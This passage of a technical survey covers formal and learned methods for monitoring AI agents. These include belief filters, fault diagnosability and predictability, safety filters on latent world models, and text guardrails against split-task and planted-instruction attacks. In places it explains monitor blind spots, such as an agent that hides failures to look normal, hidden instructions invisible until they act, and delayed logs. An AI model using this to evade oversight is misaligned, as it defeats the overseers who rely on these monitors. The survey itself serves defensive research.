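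Neither method was always better in their tests, which used 50 simulated records per benchmark and allowed one second per risk estimate. On one airport model with about 20,000 states and a more complicated sensor, tracking beliefs failed on all 50 records within 100 steps, while model checking completed all 50 to the full 500 steps. On a refuelling benchmark with 90,000 states, tracking beliefs completed all 50 records at 500 steps and the exact model checker completed 46. The number of beliefs didn't explode there because the unknown choices led to only a handful of distinct ones.

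Taking the worst case can fix the earlier failure with the pot on high. Suppose the designer adds a burner setting to the model but gives no probability for it. After two quiet steps, the worst case is that the burner has been on high throughout, the pot is on the third level, and a fire is certain. The monitor reports a risk of 1 and triggers just in time. But it does the same in every kitchen, including those where the burner is on low and the true risk is 0.125. The problem can be worse for an AI agent. If the model allows the agent to do anything at any moment, the worst case is nearly always a disaster, so the monitor would trigger almost constantly. The method works best when only a few choices are unknown and the model limits what each can lead to.

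### Probabilities known only within limits

Skurka and colleagues use *interval hidden Markov models*, which give each transition probability a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. The monitor reports the highest risk that any model within those bounds would give. If the true model is one of them, the reported risk can't be lower than the ideal monitor's. This calculation also takes polynomial time, because choosing a value within each interval is like making an unknown choice in a Markov decision process.

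If the pot's chance of rising a level is between 0.4 and 0.6, the risk after two quiet steps is between $0.4^3$ and $0.6^3$, or 0.064 and 0.216. The monitor reports the upper bound, 0.216. With a threshold of 0.2, it fires one step earlier than a monitor given the exact chance of 1/2, in time to catch the pots that burn at step three.

The method learns the bounds from simulated runs in which the hidden states are visible. Each interval starts out almost as wide as possible, for example from 0.01 to 0.99. After $N$ visits to a state, $k$ of which led to the transition in question, a bound $p$ becomes

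$$p' = \frac{n p + k}{n + N},$$

where $n$ is the weight of the earlier evidence. When new data fall outside the old intervals, the method uses a smaller $n$, so that the old bounds count for less. It also looks for records where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart and collects more runs near those, since ordinary sampling rarely visits the unlikely parts of a model.

With enough data, the bounds converge on the true probabilities, but with limited data the true probabilities can fall outside them. If $n = 10$ and a state with a true transition probability of 1/2 has been visited 100 times, the interval is about 0.09 wide and has about a 37% chance of missing 1/2. The monitor is therefore "cautious" when its intervals contain the true probabilities, but the update rule doesn't guarantee that they do at any stated confidence level.

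In the experiments, the intervals still worked as intended in most cases. On one benchmark with two moving robots, an ordinary hidden Markov model learned from data underestimated the risk for almost half of the records, while the interval version almost always overestimated it. Most of the ordinary model's errors were small, but on a benchmark with some rarely visited regions it assigned low risks to highly dangerous records. The intervals there stayed wide for lack of data, so the reported risk stayed high. In one example, each estimate took 20 milliseconds instead of 1.8, a small delay for an agent that takes several seconds per action.

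Skurka and colleagues also ran tests that withheld some of the system's variables from the learner, as would happen if a designer left something out. Their convergence guarantee no longer applies then. In most of these tests, the interval monitor still missed fewer alarms than the ideal monitor. But in a coarse version of the game snakes and ladders, it significantly underestimated some risks and missed more alarms at certain thresholds. Intervals allow for errors in the probabilities of moving between listed states, and they protect against a missing state only by accident.

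Model size is also a limit. On an airport model with about 10,800 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one, and on a model twice that size, learning didn't finish within twelve hours.

### A language model as the sensor

For an AI agent, the hardest part of the recursion to supply is $O(z \mid s)$. An antenna's observations are a few numbers, but an agent's are emails, tool results and lines of reasoning. Nobody can write down the probability of a particular email given that the agent has misunderstood its task. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes asking a language model instead. The model reads the latest evidence and returns a probability $q_t(s)$ for each hidden state on a fixed list. The filter then combines these with its own prediction:

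$$b_t(s) \propto q_t(s)^{\eta}\,\tilde b_t(s).$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets how much weight the filter gives the language model's answer, from 0 (none) to 1 (full weight). The language model acts only as a sensor and makes no decisions. People can check the log of beliefs afterwards to see how its answers affected the result.

The recursion needs the probability of the evidence given the state, but $q_t(s)$ is the probability of a state given the evidence. Smyth had the same problem with the neural network for the antennas and divided by the prior probability of each state. Dixon's formula omits this division, so it counts the language model's implicit prior over states as if it were new evidence.

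This can hide a growing danger. Suppose the filter's prediction puts the probability of a dangerous state at 30%, and the next message contains no relevant information. A well-calibrated language model might then return its base rate for such states, say 5%. The belief should stay at 30%, as it does with Smyth's division. Dixon's formula lowers it to 2.2% with $\eta = 1$ and to 9% with $\eta = 0.5$. A series of uninformative messages would keep lowering the belief, as if each one were evidence of safety. Dixon's optimality proof doesn't remove this error. It shows that the update is the unique solution to an optimisation problem that balances the filter's prediction against the language model's answer, and that problem already treats the answer as evidence.

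Reusing evidence causes an error in the other direction. If the language model sees the whole log at every step, it will count the same warning each time. In the pot example, counting one lit reading twice would raise the risk from 0.333 to 0.46. A designer can avoid this by showing the model only what is new, although a single message may be hard to interpret without the earlier ones. Lowering $\eta$ reduces both errors but also weakens genuine evidence.

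Dixon tests the method on the stock market, with four hidden states (risk-on, neutral, risk-off and crisis). Neutral was the most probable state 84% of the time, and risk-on never was. The probabilities of risk-off and crisis rose during the turmoil over US tariffs in March and April 2025 and during the fighting between Israel and Iran that June. This pattern is economically plausible, as Dixon says, but it is weak evidence that the beliefs were accurate, because the language model may have learned about those events in training. Dixon recommends the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities, but doesn't report one. Dixon also doesn't compare the filtered beliefs with the language model's unfiltered answers, so the results don't show how much the filter adds.

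The score that gives the paper its name is the product of the *entropy* of the belief (how spread out it is), one plus a measure of how much the belief has just changed, and the average loss on the worst 5% of recent days. An overseer shouldn't use it as an alarm, because when the belief puts all its probability on one state, the entropy and the score are both zero, even if that state is a crisis. A pot known to be on the third level would score zero despite a 50% chance of catching fire in the next step. Dixon intends the score to measure the risk of relying on an uncertain model. The average of $r(s)$ over the belief is better for deciding when to step in. It works just as well with a language model as the sensor, provided that the designer divides out the prior and checks the probabilities against labelled runs.

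## Whether a hidden fault can be detected or predicted at all

A belief update uses all the evidence in the record, but it can't distinguish a dangerous run from a safe one that leaves the same record. Control theorists can check for this problem before anyone builds a monitor. They model the system as a finite set of states linked by events, such as "heat on" or "email sent". Sensors miss some of these events, and a *fault* is usually one of them. The record of a run is the list of events the sensors reported, and control theorists ask whether any monitor could recognise the fault from that list.

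### Faults that always show up

In 1995, Sampath and colleagues called a fault *diagnosable* if the record always proves, within a bounded number of further steps, that it has happened. The tutorial by Yin (2019), *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, restates their definition. Let $L$ be the set of possible runs and $P(w)$ the record that a run $w$ leaves. The fault is diagnosable if, for every run $s$ that ends with the fault, there is a number $n$ such that every continuation $t$ of at least $n$ events satisfies

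$$\text{for all } w \in L:\quad P(w) = P(st) \;\Rightarrow\; w \text{ contains the fault}.$$

In other words, $n$ steps after the fault, no fault-free run could have left the same record.

Suppose a stove's thermostat switches the heat on and off in strict alternation and logs each switch. If it sticks, the log doesn't record the fault itself, but every later entry is "on". A working thermostat never logs "on" twice in a row. If the thermostat sticks just after an "off", the first "on" looks normal and the second reveals the fault. If it sticks just after an "on", the next entry reveals it. The fault is therefore diagnosable, with $n = 2$.

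Now suppose that a working thermostat may also repeat "on" any number of times when the kitchen is cold. The stuck thermostat behaves as before, but a working one could now leave the same endless series of "on" entries, so the fault is no longer diagnosable. This matters for overseers of AI agents because an agent's normal behaviour is far more varied than a thermostat's. The more varied the safe runs, the more likely one of them matches a dangerous run.

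### Sets of states, and two copies of the system

A *diagnoser* is a monitor that keeps the set of all states the system could be in, given the record. The thermostat has three states: waiting to switch on (A), waiting to switch off (B) and stuck (F). At the start, the set is {A, F}, because the thermostat may already have stuck. An "on" entry changes the set to {B, F}, and an "off" entry changes it back. Two "on" entries in a row leave only {F}, and the diagnoser reports a fault. Each set contains every state that has a probability above zero in the corresponding belief.

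While the thermostat works, the set alternates between {A, F} and {B, F}, so the diagnoser can never rule out that the thermostat has just stuck. The definition allows this because it only requires the diagnoser to become certain eventually after a fault happens.

As Yin explains, updating the set of possible states during a run takes little compute, but a system with $N$ states can have up to $2^N$ such sets, so checking them all in advance is often impossible. A faster test runs two copies of the system side by side, one in which the fault occurs and one in which it never does, and requires both to produce the same record. The fault is diagnosable if and only if the pair cannot go round a loop after the fault, because such a loop would let a faulty run and a fault-free run match forever.

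In the first kitchen, the pair can start at (A, F), where both copies log "on" and move to (B, F). The working copy can then log only "off" and the stuck copy can log only "on", so their logs can no longer match. In the cold kitchen, the working copy can log "on" again and stay in B. The pair (B, F) then leads back to itself, which is the loop that the test is designed to find.

A system with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs, which a computer can search quickly. If the search finds no loop, a single $n$ covers every faulty run, because the two copies can't visit the same pair twice after the fault and so can't match for more steps than there are pairs.

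The test can also show why a monitor misses a fault. A designer can run it on both the raw log and the symbolic states that the monitor keeps. If the fault is diagnosable only from the log, the abstraction removed the necessary evidence. If it isn't diagnosable from the log either, the log never contained enough evidence.

### Certainty, or very good odds

The 1995 definition treats all possible runs alike, however unlikely they are. If a working thermostat in the cold kitchen repeats "on" with probability 1/2, it will produce twenty repeats in a row about once in a million tries. A monitor should raise an alarm after twenty repeats, yet the definition counts the fault as undetectable. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) finds the strict condition unsuitable for the same reason. When tests give random results, nearly every result is possible with or without the fault, so almost nothing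 satisfies the condition.

In 2005, Thorsley and Teneketzis proposed two weaker versions. The first, *A-diagnosability*, still requires certainty but tolerates a shrinking share of exceptions. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems*, restate it: for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is an $n_0$ such that, after any fault and any $n \ge n_0$ further events,

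$$\Pr(\text{the record still fits a fault-free run}) < \varepsilon.$$

In their example, a fault has a 20% chance at each step of producing an event that never occurs without it. The chance that the event hasn't appeared after $n$ steps is $0.8^n$, which is about 1% after 20 steps. The fault doesn't meet the 1995 definition, because the event might never appear, but it does meet this one.

A second fault in the same example has a 30% chance at each step of producing a different telltale event. One monitor can observe only the first event and another only the second, so each can detect only one of the faults, but together they detect both without exchanging information. An overseer could similarly combine a monitor of an agent's commands with a monitor of its network traffic, as long as every fault leaves a trace in at least one of them.

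Passing this test doesn't mean that a monitor can confirm that a run is fault-free. *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems* (Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux, 2014) separates the two tasks with an example of a system in which a monitor almost surely recognises every faulty run, but the fault-free runs, half of the total, remain ambiguous forever. A long record without the telltale event makes a fault very unlikely but never rules it out.

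The second version, *AA-diagnosability*, requires only that after a fault, the monitor's posterior probability of a fault eventually gets as close to one as desired. The monitor never has to be certain, and it may be wrong with some small probability.

Suppose an agent's tool calls normally fail 10% of the time, and a corrupted configuration raises that to 30%. Any sequence of successes and failures can occur in either condition, so no record ever proves the fault, and it is not A-diagnosable. But each failure multiplies the odds of corruption by $0.3/0.1 = 3$, and each success multiplies them by $0.7/0.9 = 7/9$. If 30 of 100 calls fail, the odds have changed by a factor of

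$$3^{30} \times (7/9)^{70} \approx 4.7 \text{ million}.$$

If only 10 of 100 calls fail, the odds of a fault fall by a factor of about 110,000. Over many calls, the failure rate settles near 30% if the fault is present and near 10% if it is not, so the posterior converges on the truth. The fault is therefore AA-diagnosable, and a monitor usually needs only a few dozen calls for strong evidence.

However, no fixed delay is long enough to detect the fault in every faulty run, as *Fault Diagnosis in Probabilistic Systems* (Haddad, 2016) shows with a similar pair of rates. A corrupted agent might succeed in its first 50 calls by luck. That would lower the estimated odds that it is corrupted by a factor of about 290,000, and it would take 12 failures in a row to bring them back to where they started. The chance of a corrupted agent having 50 straight successes is about one in 56 million, so this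 hardly matters in practice.

A wrong model can produce a milder form of the same delay much more often. Suppose the monitor's model dates any corruption from the start of the run, but the configuration actually becomes corrupted after call 50. By then, a typical clean record of 5 failures and 45 successes has lowered the odds of corruption by a factor of more than 300. The monitor needs nearly 40 more calls, on average, to bring the odds back to where they started. A model that allows the fault to begin at any time avoids most of this delay, because the probability of a recent fault never falls close to zero.

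### How hard it is to check

The two-copy test checks the 1995 definition in polynomial time. Bertrand and colleagues proved that checking A-diagnosability, one of the probabilistic versions, is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient algorithm for all cases is very unlikely. They also found an error in a polynomial-time procedure that other researchers had published in 2013.

Probabilities make the problem harder because comparing the faulty run with a single fault-free run is no longer enough. The faulty run might match one fault-free run for a while, then diverge from it and match another. The test therefore has to track all the fault-free runs that still match, which again requires using sets of states.

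The monitor can also be very large. Bertrand and colleagues describe systems with $2n + 2$ states for which an exact diagnoser needs at least $2^n$ memory states. A revealing event can arrive at any time, and its meaning depends on what happened $n$ observations earlier, so the diagnoser must store the last $n$ observations. For $n = 20$, a system with 42 states needs a diagnoser with more than a million memory states.

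Their 2014 paper left AA-diagnosability open. The same three researchers settled it two years later in *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems*, which shows that a polynomial-time test exists. Lefaucheux, in *Approximate Diagnosis and Opacity of Stochastic Systems*, explains how it works. The test looks at pairs of states, one faulty and one fault-free, that the same record can lead to. (The fault-free state must belong to a group of states that the system never leaves.) For each pair, it compares the future records that the two states would produce, using the distance

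$$d = \max_E \big(P_1(E) - P_2(E)\big),$$

where $E$ ranges over all sets of infinite records. If the distance is 1 for every such pair, the fault is AA-diagnosable. For the tool calls, $E$ can be "more than 20% of calls fail in the long run". Its probability is 1 with the corrupted configuration and 0 without it, so the distance is 1.

If the designer only wants the posterior to reach a fixed level, such as 95%, the goal is less demanding but harder to check, because no algorithm can decide every case.

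| Question about a finite probabilistic model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does the record prove the fault, with probability tending to one? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does the posterior get as close to one as desired? | Polynomial time |
| Does it do so with one delay for all faulty runs? | Undecidable |
| Does the posterior reach a fixed level, such as 95%? | Undecidable |
| Can a monitor announce the fault before it occurs? | NLOGSPACE-complete (within polynomial time) |

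"Undecidable" means no program answers the question correctly for every model. A designer may still be able to answer it for one particular model, or can simulate runs and measure how high the posterior gets.

### Announcing a fault before it happens

A fault can be diagnosable but impossible to predict. The thermostat may stick at any moment, and until it does, its record is the same as that of a thermostat that never fails, so a monitor can't predict the fault, though it can recognise it two steps afterwards.

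Genc and Lafortune defined the stronger property, *predictability*, in a 2009 paper. Yin states it using two kinds of fault-free state. From a *boundary state*, the fault may occur in the next step. From an *indicator state*, the fault is certain to occur within a finite number of steps. A fault is predictable if every run that reaches a boundary state has already passed a point at which all the states consistent with the record were indicator states. The monitor can raise its alarm at that point without missing a fault or raising a false alarm. For the thermostat, A and B are boundary states but not indicator states.

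An overseer must predict an irreversible harm to prevent it. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger and the log records the email immediately, diagnosis is as easy as it can be because the delay is zero, but the list has already gone. If a stove takes ten steps to overheat after its thermostat sticks, an overseer that notices the fault two steps late still has eight steps to act, so diagnosing the fault serves as a prediction of the fire. A designer can therefore define the "fault" as an earlier event that leads to the harm, such as the agent copying the list into a draft. Diagnosis is then enough if its delay plus the time the overseer needs to act is shorter than the gap between that event and the harm.

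Strict predictability requires certainty, which most overseers don't need. An overseer that steps in when the risk reaches 30% can act on much weaker evidence.

In another respect, the definition is too weak. The probabilistic version used by Bertrand and colleagues requires only that the fault will eventually occur with probability one. The pot with three heat levels meets this condition, so its fire counts as predictable from the first moment, however far off it is. Haddad (2026), in *Semantical and Algorithmic Features of Diagnosis and Prediction*, adds a time window for non-probabilistic systems. The alarm must come at least $k$ steps before the fault, and no fault-free run may continue for $\ell$ steps after the alarm. The pot fails this test for every $\ell$, since it can go any number of steps without burning.

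Bertrand and colleagues also combine the two tasks. Their *prediagnoser* raises an alarm once the entries so far guarantee that the fault either has happened or will happen, even if they don't show which. In one of their examples, a prediagnoser needs only one entry to raise the alarm, while an ordinary diagnoser needs two. The ambiguity doesn't matter if the overseer would respond the same way in both cases.

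### Records that arrive late

These definitions assume that each observation reaches the monitor at once. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, August 2026) drops that assumption. Its example is a heating unit whose fan can clog. In the faulty run, a sensor reports dust, the fan vibrates unobserved, and then it clogs. The unit then reports a high temperature, and after that it reports only normal air flow.

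In their example, a monitor can be sure of the clog three steps after it happens if reports arrive at most two steps late. By then it has at least the dust report and the temperature report, which occur together only after a clog. If reports can be three steps late, the monitor may have only the dust report, which also fits a fan that hasn't clogged yet. Waiting one more step would solve the problem. So for diagnosis, late reports only add to the detection delay in this example.

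A monitor that must predict a fault can't wait longer for late reports. In this model, dust always leads to a clog two steps later, so a monitor with immediate reports has two steps of warning. If reports can be up to two steps late, the dust report may not arrive until the step at which the fan clogs. Wang, Baldi and colleagues still count the clog as predictable. They revised the older definition of predictability because, when extended to late reports, it classified this case as unpredictable, which they consider too conservative. But an overseer that needs even one step to switch off the fan could get the warning too late, so classifying the clog as unpredictable is more useful for that overseer.

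The relevant delay is the number of steps the agent takes before a log entry arrives, so it grows with the agent's speed. If log entries can take 30 seconds to arrive, the monitor is up to three steps behind an agent that acts every ten seconds and up to thirty steps behind one that acts every second. Wang, Baldi and colleagues leave probabilistic systems to future work, so their method doesn't give the probability of a late warning when most reports arrive promptly but a few are slow.

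### An agent that looks normal until step 10

Suppose 2% of an organisation's agents have a hidden instruction in a configuration file that the monitor doesn't read. Until step 10, an agent with the instruction behaves exactly like one without it. Let $C = 1$ if the agent has the instruction, let $p$ be the prior probability of that, and let $z$ be the record of the first nine steps. Every possible $z$ then has the same probability in both cases, so the two factors cancel in Bayes' rule:

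$$P(C = 1 \mid z) = \frac{p\,P(z \mid C=1)}{p\,P(z \mid C=1) + (1-p)\,P(z \mid C=0)} = p.$$

The posterior probability that the agent is dangerous stays at 2% whatever the record contains. If a monitor raises an alarm on record $z$ with probability $a(z)$, its overall alarm rate is $\sum_z P(z \mid C)\,a(z)$, which is the same for both kinds of agent. A monitor that stops 10% of runs before step 10 will stop 10% of the dangerous agents and 10% of the harmless ones, just as if it had chosen the runs at random, and 98% of its alarms will be false.

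A better monitor would not change this, because the argument applies to any function of the record, including the judgement of a very capable language model. The overseer can only decide whether a 2% risk justifies stopping or restricting all the agents. An agent might search an inbox at step 10 and forward the messages at step 13. The overseer has three steps in which to act if the search is the agent's first unusual action, but none if the forwarding is.

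The distance $d$ extends the argument from the extreme case of exact equality to small differences. Let $E$ now range over sets of records of the first nine steps. Then $d$ is the largest possible gap between a monitor's detection rate and its false alarm rate in that period. If $d$ is 0.05, a monitor that flags 10% of harmless agents can catch at most 15% of dangerous ones before step 10.

The limit applies to a particular record, and the overseer can change what that record includes. If the monitor also read the configuration file, it might identify the dangerous agents before they took any steps.

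Another option is to change what the agent may do, which Haddad calls *active diagnosis*. One example system in the slides can represent a coding agent that edits files and runs tests in any order. At some point it corrupts a database without leaving an entry. After that, edits and the start of the next test run still look normal, but every entry after the test run starts is an error. If the agent only edits, the damage never shows. If the overseer forbids two edits in a row, the agent can make at most one more edit before it must run the tests, so an error appears within three steps. Deciding whether some set of restrictions would make a fault diagnosable is EXPTIME-complete, which makes it impractical for large models, but a designer can often find a rule like this one by hand.

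### Without a complete model of the agent

All these tests start from a model that lists the possible faults and their effects. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) calls this the main disadvantage of existing probabilistic methods of diagnosis. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with an agent that has a command line. A proof that a log reveals every fault is therefore of little use for such an agent, because it covers only the faults in the model.

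Proving that a log is insufficient requires much less. It takes only one harmful run and one harmless run that produce the same log, since an overseer can't distinguish them using the log alone. The proof doesn't require a model of the rest of the agent's behaviour, because adding more possible runs can't make those two logs differ.

The AgentDojo logs, for example, contain no explicit approvals. If an agent pays the same bill in two runs, and the user has approved the payment by telephone in only one of them, both runs leave the same log. A monitor with access only to that log therefore cannot reliably enforce a rule against unapproved payments.

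The harmless run should also be reasonably common. If it occurs once in a billion runs, a monitor can treat the record as a sign of harm and almost never be wrong. Judging how common it is takes some knowledge of ordinary behaviour, but organisations have many more records of ordinary runs than of disasters.

A second objection is that an agent, unlike a thermostat, might change its behaviour because someone is reading the log. This weakens the positive results further. The monitor detects the fault because it raises the failure rate from 10% to 30%. If the agent avoided logging enough of the failures to keep the visible rate at 10%, the monitor would have no difference to detect.

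Security researchers study this problem as *opacity*. Yin calls a system opaque if the record never proves that it is in a secret state. Opacity is thus almost the opposite of diagnosability. Lefaucheux considers systems in which whoever chooses the actions knows the exact state and can use that knowledge to hide or reveal the secret. Most of the questions about these systems are undecidable, so designers can't expect a general test of whether a log would expose an agent that is trying to conceal something.

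An insufficiency proof still holds despite this objection if the agent could produce both runs while being watched. Being able to react gives the agent more ways to make a harmful run look harmless, but it adds no entries to the log. A designer can therefore check a log before building a monitor for it. The designer chooses a harm, finds the most ordinary safe run that resembles it, and compares the records of the harmful and safe runs up to the last step at which intervention would still work.

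## Monitors that learn their own state

In most of the monitors described so far, a person chose what the state should contain, such as ProbGuard's predicates or the running maxima in *SafetyDrift*. A neural network can instead learn during training to convert the raw record, such as camera images or text, into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that have no preset meaning but help predict what happens next.

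Letting a monitor learn its own state saves a lot of work but removes a safeguard. A designer who lists the heat of a pot as a hidden variable can track a belief about it even if no sensor measures it. If a network never receives any sign of heat, nothing in its training leads it to represent heat. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, call the first case a known unknown and the second an unknown unknown. They used two cooking tasks with a robot arm to test how a safety system behaves when its learned state leaves out the dangerous quantity.

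### Overheating wax and spilling rice

Both tasks use a *latent world model*. An encoder turns each observation into a latent state $z$, and a second network predicts the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and the robot's action $a$. A classifier $\ell(z)$ gives a safety margin, which is negative if the state is unsafe.

In the first task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax must not get hotter than 72°C. One model received colour and infrared images, and the other received only colour images. The infrared camera shows temperature directly, while the colour camera shows at most that some of the wax has melted. For each model, the researchers trained a *safety filter*, an overseer that scores each proposed action by

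$$Q(z,a) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\}.$$

The filter scores an action $a$ by the smallest safety margin the run will reach if the robot takes $a$ now and then acts as safely as it can. If the score is too low, the filter replaces the action with the highest-scoring one.

Without a filter, the robot would leave the pan on the hotplate. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 of its trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of its 20.

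The colour-only filter did intervene, on average at about 69°C (converted from image brightness), slightly earlier than the infrared filter's 71°C, though with much more variation. But the action it then chose usually left the pan where it was. Its model hadn't learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating. When the researchers had the model predict the outcome of a recorded lift, it wrongly forecast a violation.

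In a simulation from the same paper, a vehicle heats up inside a circular hot region, cools down outside it, and breaks the safety rule if it gets too hot. In the colour images, an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves the region. The colour-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the region, where no image would show it as burnt, and the vehicle overheated. A filter that also received infrared images drove the vehicle out in time. The colour-only filter failed even though it was trained on correct labels, which came from the vehicle's true heat.

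In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and it must not spill any. One model received only colour images, and the other also received readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger. The training data contained 650 runs, half of them with an empty bottle. The researchers then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and no intervention, and recorded the forecast for each short sequence of actions that caused a spill. The colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of these sequences, while the model with the touch sensor did so for only one.

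### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues call the problem with the wax an *estimation gap*: the observations are not enough to determine whether the system is violating its safety constraint now. The problem with the rice is a *prediction gap*: a violation is visible once it happens, but the observations don't allow a reliable forecast. (Diagnosability and predictability are the formal counterparts, although they concern what any monitor could infer, not what one trained model has learned.)

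To measure an estimation gap, the researchers use *mutual information*. Let $X$ be an observation and $Y$ the label "safe" or "unsafe" at that moment. If $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, measured as entropy, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation, then

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 for a useless sensor to 1 for a perfect one. Nobody can compute $H(Y \mid X)$ exactly for camera images, so Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier on the encoder's output and use its average cross-entropy error instead. Apart from sampling noise, this error can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so the estimated share is a lower bound on the true share. A low estimate may mean that the image contains little information about $Y$, or that the encoder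 and classifier failed to extract it.

| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |

Accuracy can be misleading when most moments are safe. For the wax, the colour camera is almost as accurate as the infrared one. But if 13% of the images showed overheated wax, a classifier that always answered "safe" would also have an accuracy of 0.870, without removing any of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheated.

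*Balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, would give that classifier 0.5. The researchers argue that mutual information separates the two cameras more sharply than either accuracy measure does, but this is partly an effect of scale. If balanced accuracy is rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, the cameras score 0.25 and 0.97, which is a wider gap than mutual information gives. A better reason to use mutual information is that it evaluates probabilities, which an overseer with a threshold depends on.

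Neither measure shows the prediction gap. Colour images score 0.962 on the rice task because spilled rice is easy to see. To test forecasts, the researchers gave each model three steps of observations, had it predict the next 16 steps without further observations, and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. Even in this test, the colour-only model was right 98.2% of the time and the model with touch 98.5%.

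The two models disagreed on only about 1% of the samples. In those cases, the colour-only model was right 25% of the time and the other model was right 75% of the time. This difference barely changes the average score because most samples are easy, so one could not tell from the average that the colour-only model would underestimate more than half of the spills in the live trials. It is therefore better to score a monitor separately on the last few steps before a harm.

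### Two remedies that cost caution

The obvious remedy is to add the missing sensor. For the wax, Kim and colleagues used the infrared camera only during training. The new model received colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images. Training this way can't add information to a colour image, and the share of uncertainty removed stayed low, at 0.15. But the filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

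The extra training seems to have taught the model what lifting does, though not how hot the wax is. The filter intervened at about 67°C on average, with a spread of about 4 degrees, while the filter with a working infrared camera intervened at about 71°C, with a spread of 1.5. The filter without the camera would keep a cook's pan safe, but would often take it off the heat too early.

For the rice, the researchers changed the alarm threshold by *conformal calibration*, without changing the model. They took 50 runs that ended in a spill, noted the model's predicted spill probability just before each spill, and set the threshold so that about 12% of these probabilities fell below it. If future spills resemble the recorded ones, the overseer should miss no more than about 12% of them. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the colour-only model, which had assigned very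 low probabilities to many real spills.

With these thresholds, both overseers stopped 43 of 50 pours from a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the overseer with touch stopped 20 of 50 harmless pours and the colour-only one stopped 41. The colour-only overseer stopped 86% of dangerous pours and 82% of harmless ones, which is hardly better than choosing at random. Calibration controlled missed alarms as intended, but it could not help the colour-only overseer distinguish full bottles from empty ones that look the same.

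### A safety filter that reads text

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the same kind of filter to language-model agents. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that they fine-tuned in simulators. Its latent state encodes the last $H$ steps of text observations $o$ and actions $a$:

$$z_t = \mathcal{E}(o_{t-H:t},\ a_{t-H:t-1}).$$

ReGuard uses this state to estimate how close the run will come to failure if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative estimate means failure is unavoidable. ReGuard is trained on what happens in the simulator, such as a collision or an overspent budget, so it doesn't depend on whether an action sounds dangerous.

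In one test, a language model steered a vehicle around obstacles. When ReGuard chose every action itself, the vehicle reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a filter with direct access to the simulator's state and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training. But ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, detecting only 56% of the actions that its own fallback could not make safe afterwards. In a second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o with no special training.

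These tests show that a model can learn a useful safety state from text, but the text already contains the important quantities. The driving prompt gives the vehicle's position and heading and its distances to the obstacles and road edges. The simulated vehicle has no other changing state. A third test, in which the guardrail advises a simulated driver, comes closer to including a hidden variable because the driver may ignore the advice, but the researchers gave the guardrail the correct steering action.

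The theory also makes little allowance for hidden variables. In a footnote, Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that one latent state can correspond to several real states, and that a robust filter would have to keep all of them safe. For simplicity, their main derivation assumes that each latent state corresponds to only one real state. For a pot with an unknown heat level, that assumption would remove the uncertainty that matters.

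### Written and compressed memories

Even when the text contains all the evidence, a monitor may have to connect a message near the start of a run with an action hundreds of steps later. The *SafetyDrift* tests showed that a short window of recent actions does little to help.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, keep a written memory instead. Their system, ShadowMem, was called MAGE in an earlier version. Before each action, a language model updates a short set of notes $m$ with anything relevant to security from the latest step $s$:

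$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}).$$

A judge then approves or rejects the proposed action using only $m_t$. One small model does both jobs, and it was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate detection, useful work and low compute use. Because the judge never rereads the entire run, total compute grows in proportion to the run's length rather than to its square.

The update has the same form as the belief update in a hidden Markov model. But unlike a belief under a correct model, written notes can lose useful evidence, since the language model has to select what to write down before it is clear what will matter.

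In one test, a malicious user split a harmful task into a series of innocent-looking tool calls. The attack always succeeded against the undefended agent, but only 8.3% of the time with ShadowMem. ShadowMem also preserved 94.4% of the agent's performance on harmless tasks. In another test, attackers repeatedly planted instructions in material that the agent read, and none succeeded. ShadowMem caught most attacks near the first malicious turn, so the operator would often have had time to respond. In both tests, the evidence appeared in text that ShadowMem reads. The researchers excluded attacks that corrupt the agent's own memory or gradually shift its goals.

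Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACE* that it is better to choose the evidence after seeing the whole run. One network compresses the complete record into 16 latent vectors. A second network reads the original record together with these vectors and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe. The vectors are meant to point the second network to the important passages, while it still has access to the full record.

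TRACE classified 91.6% of runs correctly on the ASSEBench benchmark, compared with 83.1% for MAGE, when both used Qwen3-8B as the underlying model. On R-Judge, TRACE scored 93.4% and MAGE scored 92.6%. The difference is probably smaller on R-Judge because its runs average only two or three turns, so a monitor has little earlier information to retain.

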